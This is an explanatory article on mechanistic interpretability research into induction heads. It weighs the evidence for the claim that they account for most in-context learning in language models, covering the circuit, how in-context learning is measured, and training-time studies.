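# Whether induction heads drive in-context learning

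## Induction heads and the claim made for them

An induction head is a component of a language model that continues a pattern by finding how it continued earlier in the text. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and some lines later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The head finds the first "Aunt", attends to the word after it, and makes "Sally" more probable as the next word.

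Two papers from the AI company Anthropic drew attention to induction heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found them in very small models and worked out how they operate. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads, or looser versions of them, account for most in-context learning in language models of every size. In-context learning is when a model gets better at prediction, or at a task, by using material in its prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers set during training). For example, a model whose prompt pairs three English words with their French equivalents will usually translate a fourth. Researchers still disagree about whether one simple mechanism accounts for most of this ability or only part of it.

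### How a transformer predicts the next token

The models are transformers, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. At each position, it outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry is the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the training text.

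Error is measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, expressed in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Because the scale is logarithmic, a fall of 0.4 nats means the correct token's probability has risen by a factor of about 1.5, whatever its starting value.

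Inside the model, each token begins as a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer in turn reads from these vectors and adds its results to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream. Later layers can use what an early layer wrote unless some component cancels it. The vector is long enough for different components to write to different parts of it without interfering with each other, so one position can carry several pieces of information at once.

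A standard layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons). The attention heads bring information from earlier positions to the current one, while the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads are thus the only route by which an earlier word can affect a later prediction, so any mechanism of in-context learning must use them. An MLP can further process what a head brings in, and much of the early work avoided this complication by using attention-only models, which have no MLPs.

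After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the logits as a sum, with one term from each attention head, one from each MLP and one from the original token. Researchers can use this sum to see how much a head directly raises a given token's logit. The sum does not isolate the head's indirect effects, which arise when its output changes what later layers compute.

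### The two-head circuit

For each position *i*, an attention head computes a weight $a_{i,j}$ for every position *j* up to and including *i*. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*. The query-key part of the head determines where the head attends. It compares a query, computed from the current position, with a key computed from each candidate position, and gives better matches higher attention weights. The output-value part, the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. Induction depends on the two parts having separate parameters, because this lets a head select a position using one piece of information and copy a different piece from it.

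In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trace the circuit on the five tokens "a b c a b", where c would continue the pattern.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends at every position to the position just before it and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The third position, which holds c, now also carries the information "preceded by b".
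2. In a later layer, at the fifth position, the induction head computes its query from the current token, b. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at the third position stands for b. Query and key match, and most of the attention goes to the third position.
3. The output-value part takes the identity of the token at the third position, c, and writes it into the stream at the fifth in a form that raises the logit of c.

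In Elhage and colleagues' account, the central trick is that each key describes the token one place back. The identity of c does not affect the match in the second step, but it provides all the content of the third. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads they examined attend to a special marker at the start of the text and contribute nothing.

The circuit does not depend on what the tokens mean. The rule, which researchers write as `[A][B] … [A] → [B]`, applies to any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A model also stores statistics about common pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but those do not help predict a surname that appears for the first time in the prompt.

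Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that adds information about position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends from the current token to its previous occurrence and copies that occurrence's position back to the current token. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends to the token there. Both mechanisms need two heads in sequence.

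### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, no earlier head has written to the residual stream when the attention weights are computed. The key at the third position of "a b c a b" can therefore reflect only the token c and its position, but induction needs it to reflect the preceding b as well. The attention score between the final b and that position depends only on the two tokens and their positions, so it would be the same if a different token came before c.

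Elhage and colleagues describe a one-layer, attention-only model as a collection of "skip-trigrams", rules by which an earlier token and the current token together make some third token more likely. For instance, if "Israel" appears earlier in the text and the current token is the fragment "K", the model raises the probability of "nes", on the way to "Knesset". In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning they raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared, in places where general statistics made those tokens plausible. This is a crude form of in-context learning, because it doesn't take into account how the text used the token last time.

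*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves the limitation for a task in which the model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. For a one-layer transformer that solves this task on inputs of length *n*, the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to *n*. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a constant number of heads, a constant vector length and precision that grows only as the logarithm of *n*.

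In the proof, Alice holds a string of *k* bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, whose index only he knows. They build an input sequence from Alice's bits, with Bob putting a question mark before the bit he wants, a zero before each of the others, and another question mark at the end. The correct induction output at the final question mark is the bit Bob wants. A head in a one-layer model computes a weighted average, and Alice's share of that average does not depend on Bob's symbols. She can therefore summarise her share in a message whose length is proportional to the model's size, and Bob can finish the computation himself. If a small model solved the task, a short message would let Bob recover any of *k* arbitrary bits, which is impossible. The argument fails with a second layer, because the first layer has already mixed each of Alice's bits with the symbol before it.

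The theorem describes how the required model size grows with context length, and its bound is loose at practical sizes. For a one-layer model with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision, the product of these three numbers is about 147,000, far above the 8,192-token context of the models that Anthropic trained. So the theorem alone does not rule out induction in such a model. The stronger practical evidence comes from Olsson and colleagues, who looked for induction heads in their standard one-layer models and found that none ever formed. Two layers are enough for induction, and *What One Cannot, Two Can (2025)* extends this result to heads that match on any number of preceding tokens instead of one.

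### A definition by behaviour

Researchers can identify the circuit from the weights of a small attention-only model. With MLPs in the way this becomes much harder, so Olsson and colleagues chose a definition that they could apply to any model by running it. The test text is a list of random tokens, repeated. A head counts as an induction head if it shows two properties on that text:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to the token that followed the current token last time.
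- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

(The paper's formal wording of prefix matching reverses the order by having the attended token "followed by" the current one, but its explanation and examples make the intended meaning clear.) Random tokens matter because other heads could pass the test on ordinary English. A head that attended to words that often come next would look like an induction head on a novel but fail on a list of random tokens.

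The prefix-matching score puts a number on the first property. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, state it for a list of *N* tokens that appears twice, so that the first copy fills positions 1 to *N* and the second fills positions *N* + 1 to 2*N*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\,k+1}$$

The *k*-th token of the second copy stands at position *N* + *k*. The same token stood at *k* in the first copy, and the token that followed it stood at *k* + 1. The score is the average attention that goes to this last position. Take the list A B C D, repeated once, and suppose that a head has the following attention weights (the numbers are invented):

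| Current token | On first A | On first B | On first C | On first D | On the second copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Second B | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Second C | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

An induction head would attend from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and from the second C to the first D. The attention weights for these pairs are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90, which average to a score of 0.80. A pure previous-token head would score 0 on the same text. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.17, and longer lists are better because they lower this baseline.

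Papers measure the score differently. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times and average over ten such texts. Fittschen and colleagues repeat 128 tokens once, which puts chance at about 0.008, and count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 common tokens and report mean scores for four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the base versions, before any training to follow instructions, the means run from 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 for Mistral-7B. These averages are strikingly high given a chance level near one in a thousand, and the average Mistral head would pass the 0.3 cut-off. Scores from different papers are therefore best compared with care. Olsson and colleagues describe the property as a continuum, with a clear group of heads far above chance.

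To measure the second property, copying, they compute how much a head raises each token's logit, take the attended token's share of that increase, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so they did not meet the definition of an induction head.

A behavioural test is easy to apply to different models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the criterion to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward. However, the test detects only the literal copying of repeated sequences. Some later papers define induction heads more broadly, which affects the answer to whether these heads drive in-context learning.

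### What the hypothesis says

Literal copying could hardly account for most in-context learning, and Olsson and colleagues do not suggest that it does. Their hypothesis is that, in large transformers, induction heads might be what produces "the actual majority of all in-context learning". They spell it out in two steps. First, large models contain circuits that work in the same way as the two-layer circuit, or similarly, but complete patterns by resemblance:

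`[A*][B*] … [A] → [B]`, where `A*` ≈ `A` and `B*` ≈ `B`

The tokens can be quite different, as long as they resemble each other in some internal space of the model. The second claim is that these circuits carry out most of the in-context learning in large models.

Translation illustrates the "fuzzy" rule. Suppose a prompt contains a French sentence followed by the first half of its English translation. A head that matched on meaning could find the French word `A*` that corresponds to the current English word `A`, attend to the next French word `B*`, and promote its English equivalent `B`. Olsson and colleagues also describe this as a nearest-neighbour method, in which the model finds the most similar earlier case in the prompt and predicts a similar outcome. The mechanism would need little change, because an induction head compares whatever earlier layers have written into the stream. If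 they have written something more abstract than a token's identity, the comparison becomes more abstract too.

The definition of an induction head is based on its behaviour on random tokens, but the hypothesis is about what such heads do on real text, where most of the useful resemblances are inexact. The hypothesis needs a link between the two, and much of the dispute is about whether one exists. The paper also treats in-context learning as the fall in loss from early to late tokens of a text, whereas much later work measures accuracy on tasks with worked examples.

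If the claim held, a central ability of language models would have a mechanism that people can understand. Olsson and colleagues give this as a main reason for caring about the question, and they connect it to safety. In-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long prompt. Some researchers have also worried that it might conceal "mesa-optimization", in which a model runs its own optimisation process that training never specified. A nearest-neighbour lookup would be much less worrying. The idea remains influential. Sawant and Krejčí write that the field widely considers induction a fundamental building block of in-context learning. But it could be one of many, and induction heads could account for only a modest share of in-context learning.

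### How strong the original evidence was

Olsson and colleagues drew that distinction themselves. They separate the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning from the claim that they contribute the majority, and they grade the evidence separately for three groups among the 34 transformers they studied. The small attention-only models have one to six layers and no MLPs. The small models with MLPs have the same range of depths. The large models have 4 to 40 layers and between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. Their summary gives the strongest evidence for each combination:

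| Models | Evidence that induction heads contribute some | Evidence that they contribute the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Six arguments stand behind these grades:

1. Induction heads form during the same short stretch of early training in which in-context learning improves abruptly.
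2. When a change to the architecture makes induction heads easier to form, the improvement in in-context learning shifts to match.
3. Removing induction heads from small trained models greatly reduces their in-context learning.
4. Some heads in large models that meet the literal-copying definition also translate between languages and match abstract patterns.
5. In small models the weights reveal how induction heads work, and the same mechanism could plausibly serve more general in-context learning.
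6. Small and large models behave so similarly on the available measurements that a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation.

The paper also grades each argument separately, and support is thin for the majority claim in large models (the lower right-hand cell of the summary), which the headline hypothesis needs. That claim's grade of "medium, correlational" comes from Argument 1, the coincidence in timing. Argument 2 counts as weak evidence for it, Argument 4 is labeled "plausibility" and Argument 6 "analogy", and Argument 5 has no entry. The causal grades for small models come from Argument 3, which has no entry for large models because Anthropic had not run the removal experiments on them.

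## Two ways to measure in-context learning

Researchers need to measure in-context learning before they can say that induction heads account for most of it. One measure is how much a model's loss falls over the course of a text, and the other is its accuracy on tasks with worked examples. The same model can look quite different on the two measures.

### Falling loss and worked examples

The loss-based approach goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured how well transformers predict tokens at each position in a 1,024-token text. Each model's loss fell as a power law in position, so each doubling of the position cut the loss by about the same percentage. They also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as transformers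 of the same size but did worse on later ones. Olsson and colleagues regard induction heads as a major reason for this gap.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) used the term "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean performing a task that the prompt describes or demonstrates. The paper introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on such tasks. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt has as many examples as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The definition leaves open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one it learned in training.

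Olsson and colleagues chose falling loss because it is more general. It reflects anything in a text that helps with prediction, such as a character's name or the author's style, and it does not depend on which tasks a researcher picks. They admit that it does not isolate specific behaviours. They expected loss to correlate with task performance on average, but Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that removing certain heads can greatly affect one and barely affect the other.

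### The token-loss difference

Olsson and colleagues reduced the loss curve to a single number, for which Yin and Steinhardt later proposed the name "token-loss difference":

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ is the average loss at the 50th token over many texts, and $L_{500}$ is the average at the 500th. A text's language and document type are usually clear by the 50th token, so the measure leaves out the easy gains from identifying them. The 500th token is near the end of the 512-token texts that Olsson and colleagues used, and they call both choices somewhat arbitrary. They compute $L_{500} - L_{50}$ instead, so a gain of 0.4 nats comes out as −0.4. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign so that a higher value means more in-context learning.

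Two invented models show what the number leaves out. The percentages are the probabilities of the correct token that correspond to each loss:

| Model | Loss at 50th token | Loss at 500th token | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 nats (5.0%) | 2.6 nats (7.4%) | 0.4 nats |
| B | 2.4 nats (9.1%) | 2.0 nats (13.5%) | 0.4 nats |

Even model B's early predictions are better than model A's late ones, but both models get the same score because it measures only improvement within the text. Both models give the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. This figure is a ratio of geometric means, because averaging losses means averaging the logarithms of probabilities.

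The gain need not be spread evenly. If nine tokens in ten gained nothing and the tenth gained 4 nats, the average would still be 0.4 nats. Each token that gained would become about 55 times as probable, going from, say, 1% to 55%. The end of a name that the text has already used several times could easily gain that much. A mechanism that helps with only a small share of tokens can therefore produce most of the token-loss difference. This is a reason to recompute the difference without the tokens that copying can predict, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) does.

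### Why large and small models score alike

Once induction heads have formed, the models that Olsson and colleagues trained all score about 0.4 nats, from those with two layers to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The score then stays about the same for the rest of training. This is strange, because larger models are better at nearly everything else. The models also differed only slightly when Olsson and colleagues measured the fall in loss from various positions to the last token of an 8,192-token context, so the choice of positions doesn't explain the similarity. From some starting positions, the small models' loss fell slightly more than the large models' did.

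Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens. Because this lead is already present at the 50th token, the subtraction cancels it. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models have more information about the world and so need less from the context. For example, if a model can identify a famous novel from its opening words, the rest of the text adds little information about the characters. The measurement therefore misses some of large models' use of context, which happens before the 50th token.

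That explains why larger models don't score higher, but not why the scores are so nearly equal. A model that already predicts well should find it harder to gain a further 0.4 nats, because it has already used the easy information. Olsson and colleagues found it mysterious that larger models' greater ability should so closely offset this difficulty. They also warn that a constant score does not imply a constant mechanism. A large model could get part of its 0.4 nats from induction heads and the rest from something that small models lack.

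Kaplan and colleagues found steeper power laws in larger models, and took this as a sign that these models recognise patterns more quickly. This finding is compatible with the constant score because a power law describes proportional change, while the score is measured in nats. In the invented example, the same 0.4 nats is a 13% fall in loss for model A and a 17% fall for model B. Larger models can thus do more in-context learning in percentage terms but the same amount in nats.

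Olsson and colleagues found another oddity when they removed heads from small attention-only models. Removing most of the heads that were not induction heads raised the token-loss difference, which would normally indicate better in-context learning. Their explanation is that a model can often predict a token in two ways, from its general knowledge of language or from the preceding text. Suppose that removing a head damages the general knowledge and raises the loss at the 50th token from 3.0 to 3.4 nats. By the 500th token, the context can more often make up for the damage, so the loss there might rise only from 2.6 to 2.9. The model now predicts worse at both positions, but the token-loss difference has risen from 0.4 to 0.5. A change in this difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the loss at each position.

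### Accuracy on tasks

Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries a model answers correctly after seeing a few worked examples. Yin and Steinhardt, for instance, put ten input-output pairs and then a new input in each prompt, and check whether the model gives the right output.

Much of this accuracy may have nothing to do with the examples. Brown and colleagues report that on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The examples added only 6.9 percentage points to what the model could do with an instruction and the knowledge in its weights. The gain over zero-shot (few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy) is therefore a better measure of what the examples contribute, but it doesn't show what the model got from them. A large gain may mean only that the model found out how to present answers it already knew, since, as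 Brown and colleagues note, even people can find it hard to tell what format an answer should have without seeing an example.

When measured on tasks, in-context learning grows with model size, even though it looks constant in nats. Brown and colleagues compared models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance often widened as the models got larger.

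Tasks also differ in whether a model can copy the answer. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues give the example "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:", where the model should answer "pen", the first word of the new list. In an abstractive task, the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. Their example pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, and the model should answer "Cairo".

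Literal induction would fail on both examples. The extractive prompt ends in a colon, and the word after the previous colon was "foil", so a strict induction head would promote the wrong word. A model can still solve the task by copying, but it has to choose the word by its place in the list. The abstractive example contains no "Cairo" to copy. A fuzzy induction head might attend to "Athens" and "Beijing" and make capital cities in general more probable, but the connection between Egypt and Cairo would have to come from the model's weights.

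### When the answer is already in the prompt

An abstractive task can become a copying task if it has few possible answers. Suppose a model must label film reviews as positive or negative, and the prompt contains five labelled reviews. If both labels are equally common, the correct one appears at least once in 97% of prompts. A model that ignored the reviews and copied one of the five labels at random would score 50%. Without examples, the same model might produce neither label and score close to zero. Its gain over zero-shot would then be about 50 points, even though it could not distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

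To measure the effect of this label leakage, Şahin and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained one-billion-parameter model on 34 abstractive tasks. They ran each task with five normal examples, and again with five examples chosen so that none shared the query's answer. Average accuracy fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. The drop was much larger on the three tasks that required the model to judge whole sentences, from 39.2% to 4.7%. On eight translation tasks, where two words seldom have the same answer, accuracy stayed at 4.3%.

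These drops probably overstate how much copying had helped. In a task with two labels, leaving out the correct one means that all five examples have the wrong one. This misleads a model that copies, but it could also mislead one that reasonably infers from the examples that the answer is always the same. Even so, 39.2% was a poor measure of how well this model could produce an answer it had not just seen.

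### Recognising a task or learning one

Few-shot accuracy also mixes two abilities that Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a task that it already knows from training and applies what it knows. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. Recognition needs to use only the inputs and the labels, and can ignore which label goes with which input. If a model relies on recognition alone, its prediction satisfies

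$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

where the $x_i$ are the example inputs, the $y_i$ are their labels and $x_{\text{test}}$ is the query. Shuffling the labels among the examples would then make no difference.

Early evidence pointed to recognition. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that replacing the correct labels with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

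Random labels contain no mapping to learn, so a model can do well by ignoring them. Flipped labels are a harder test because the model has to follow a consistent rule that contradicts its training. Every positive review is labeled "negative", and every negative review is labeled "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models ignored the flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. The ability to use unrelated labels, such as "foo" and "bar", also appeared mainly in larger models.

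Pan and colleagues found a similar result on 16 classification datasets, with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model was about 10 points above chance after eight examples, but accuracy hardly improved with larger models or more examples. They then replaced the labels with numbers, reassigned for each prompt so that the model could not rely on associations from training. Accuracy on these abstract labels rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the correct words. Pan and colleagues caution that this could still be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model learns that 0 is a new name for a category it already had, such as "negative".

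More recent tests give a mixed picture of how well models follow flipped labels:

- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with little more than a billion parameters, gained from flipped examples on tasks that depend on understanding the given text.
- In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped labels on two sets of film reviews only 52% to 53% of the time, which is about what a coin toss would achieve.
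- *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports severe difficulty with flipped labels from prompting alone, on a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Training the model's weights on the task worked much better.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of success. A model can improve as it sees more flipped examples and still do worse than it would with ordinary labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) had already found that accuracy was usually significantly lower with flipped labels, even in the longest prompts tested.

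The distinction matters because induction heads may serve one ability more than the other. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue define recognition more narrowly, as finding the set of possible labels, and trace the two abilities to largely separate heads. Removing the recognition heads made models less likely to answer with any of the available labels, while removing the learning heads made them choose among the labels at random. Induction heads overlapped more with the recognition heads than with the learning heads, and Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads support in-context learning through recognition.

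### What would count as success

If in-context learning is measured by the token-loss difference, the majority claim is true only if induction heads, including fuzzy ones, account for more than half of the 0.4 nats. As a rough test, removing these heads should reduce the difference to below 0.2 nats, while removing the same number of other heads should not. The reduction should also come from worse predictions at the 500th token. Repeated names and phrases can contribute so much to the average that the claim could pass this test even if induction heads did little except copy.

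Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning by falling loss, so their hypothesis needs to hold only for that measure. But they acknowledge that few-shot learning has attracted more attention, and many readers will take the hypothesis to be about few-shot tasks. If it is, removing induction heads should erase more than half of the few-shot gain over zero-shot accuracy. In the TriviaQA example, few-shot accuracy would have to fall from 71.2% to below about 67.8% while zero-shot accuracy stayed near 64.3%. If both fell together, the removal might only have damaged the model's knowledge. The result would also have to hold on abstractive tasks with no leaked answers, and a claim about learning new tasks would need the same result with abstract or flipped labels.

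## Observing training: induction heads and in-context learning appear together

For large models, the best evidence for the majority claim comes from watching them train. Olsson and colleagues saved copies of 34 transformers at intervals during training, then measured the token-loss difference in each copy and the prefix-matching score of every attention head. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed and the token-loss difference jumped during the same short stretch of training, which they call the phase change.

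### The phase change

Twenty-four of the models were small, half with MLPs and half without. Anthropic trained half of each group only on internet books instead of the usual mix of web text, books and code. Six models were large, and the other four were part of an experiment with "smeared keys", a change to the architecture that makes it easier for induction heads to form. Anthropic trained each model only once. The small models have 200 snapshots each, about one for every 50 million tokens. The large ones have only 14 or 15 each, because Anthropic saved them at step numbers that doubled each time.

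The phase change occurs between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. For large models this is perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training. The token-loss difference rises from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stays there. Before the phase change, a model's loss mostly stops falling around the 50th token of a text, so it predicts little better with 500 tokens of context than with 50. Afterwards the loss keeps falling well beyond that point. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise sharply in the same period.

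The overall loss curve also has a bump. Normally the loss falls more and more slowly, but during the phase change the fall speeds up for a while, which happens nowhere else in training. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would hardly show in it, so a visible bump means a great many predictions changed.

Olsson and colleagues recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens. They then used principal component analysis to reduce each list of 10,000 losses to the two dimensions along which the snapshots differed most. When the snapshots are plotted in these two dimensions, the path of training turns sharply at the phase change. The one-layer models, which never form induction heads, gain little from context and show neither the bump nor the turn.

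### "The Dursleys" and "Mrs Potter"

To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared predictions from the start and end of the phase change on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes involved repeated text. For example, the phrase "The Dursleys" appears several times and consists of four tokens, and the last one, "leys", became much easier to predict. But the first "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict. The only two earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley", so after the phase change the model wrongly predicted the "D" of "Dursley" again.

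The mistake is better evidence than the success. Many kinds of improvement could help the model predict "leys", including a general tendency to reuse words from the text. It is harder to see why a general improvement would make "Potter" less likely, whereas induction causes this mistake when a familiar word has a new continuation. Still, this is only one passage, and Olsson and colleagues call it "anecdata". It shows only literal copying, not the fuzzy matching that the hypothesis relies on.

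### From coincidence to cause

Olsson and colleagues set out how one might argue from these observations to the majority claim:

1. Induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves greatly, in a wide variety of models.
2. Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide in so many models by pure chance, so there is almost surely some causal connection.
3. The simplest possibility is that induction heads are the main cause of the improvement.
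4. Over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in this window.
5. Induction heads are therefore responsible for about 75% of in-context learning.

They describe the final step as naive, and some of the earlier ones are also weaker than they look.

The number of models exaggerates how strong the coincidence is. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with various batch sizes (the number of texts a model processes before each update to its weights) and context sizes. They found that a simple formula predicts when induction heads start to form:

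$$N = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Here *N* is the number of training tokens, *B* is the batch size, *C* is the context size in tokens and *T* is a constant of about 574,000. If the batch size doubles, the heads form after about 55% more tokens but 23% fewer updates. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

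The models that Olsson and colleagues trained all had a context size of 8,192 tokens, and early in training they all processed about a million tokens per update. By this formula, their induction heads should form at about the same time regardless of model size, and they did. The 34 models are therefore far from 34 independent tests. If another ability also develops at a time that doesn't depend on model size, and it coincides with induction heads in one model, it will probably coincide with them in the rest. Models that shared a dataset were also trained on the same examples in the same order. But the books-only models went through a similar phase change, so a quirk of one dataset is an unlikely explanation.

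Olsson and colleagues also checked whether a scheduled change in the training settings could have triggered the phase change. In the small models, weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, changed at about 5 billion tokens, too late to have triggered it. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This rise overlapped with the small models' phase change, but the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, so the learning rate alone can't explain it.

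Even if over 75% of the final token-loss difference appears during the rise, induction heads may not account for most of it. The 75% figure implies that the difference starts below 0.1 nats, since a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats would be only 63% of the final value. Suppose it rises from 0.1 to 0.4. To account for most of the final 0.4 nats, induction heads must produce more than 0.2 of the 0.3 nats gained, or over two-thirds of the rise. If they produced only half of the rise and added nothing later, their share of the total would be about 38%, which would make the majority claim false without changing the curves.

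### How precise the timing is

The timing is well measured in the small models, where about 40 snapshots fall within the phase change, but not in the large ones. Most of the large models have snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. Two changes could happen more than a billion tokens apart and still appear simultaneous. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a coincidence is less surprising with only 15 points in time.

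Later research has often used the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI released with snapshots from their training. The snapshots have a similar gap, with none between steps 512 and 1,000, or about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, found that the ability to copy random sequences appears abruptly in this gap, while performance on more complex in-context tasks improved gradually and predictably. They suggest that copying may look abrupt partly because the snapshots are so far apart.

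Few-shot accuracy doesn't show the same jump. In Pythia models it starts to rise at about the time induction heads appear, but Yin and Steinhardt found that it keeps rising gradually throughout training. So even if the argument from timing worked for the token-loss difference, we couldn't apply its 75% figure to few-shot learning.

Aoyama and colleagues tracked the heads' attention, measured by a prefix-matching score, and the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs of tokens. Accuracy rose shortly after the score did, as one would expect if the heads were the cause. But accuracy counts only cases where the correct token is the model's top choice. When they measured how highly the model ranked the correct token, the improvement came at about the same time as the change in attention, so the delay in accuracy is weak evidence about which change caused the other.

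### Learning to combine layers

Even if induction heads and in-context learning appear at exactly the same time, they could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the phase change might be when a model learns to compose its layers, so that heads in later layers use what earlier heads have written. Induction requires composition, but so do many other possible mechanisms. Composition could then lead both to induction heads and to other sources of in-context learning, with induction heads producing only part of the jump. The one-layer models don't rule this out, because they cannot compose attention layers and so lack both induction heads and every rival mechanism that requires composition.

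The objection matters more for larger models, which have more heads and so more room for composition mechanisms that wouldn't fit in a small model. Olsson and colleagues say the most compelling alternative they see is that, above some size, these other mechanisms together might account for more of the jump than induction heads do.

There is some evidence that induction heads have company. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked several kinds of attention head in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of the models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Three other kinds emerged in a similar period:

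- Successor heads promote the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".
- Name-mover heads copy the appropriate name, such as "Anna" at the end of "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". They emerged at between 2 and 8 billion tokens.
- Copy-suppression heads lower the probability of words from earlier in the text that the model is already predicting strongly.

This makes a shared cause more plausible, but Tigges and colleagues studied specific tasks, and we can't tell from their results how much each kind of head adds to the token-loss difference. Induction heads also support the task that name-mover heads complete, so some of the name-movers' contribution may depend on induction. Name-mover heads copy names too, so in the Harry Potter example, better prediction of a repeated name might not come from induction heads alone.

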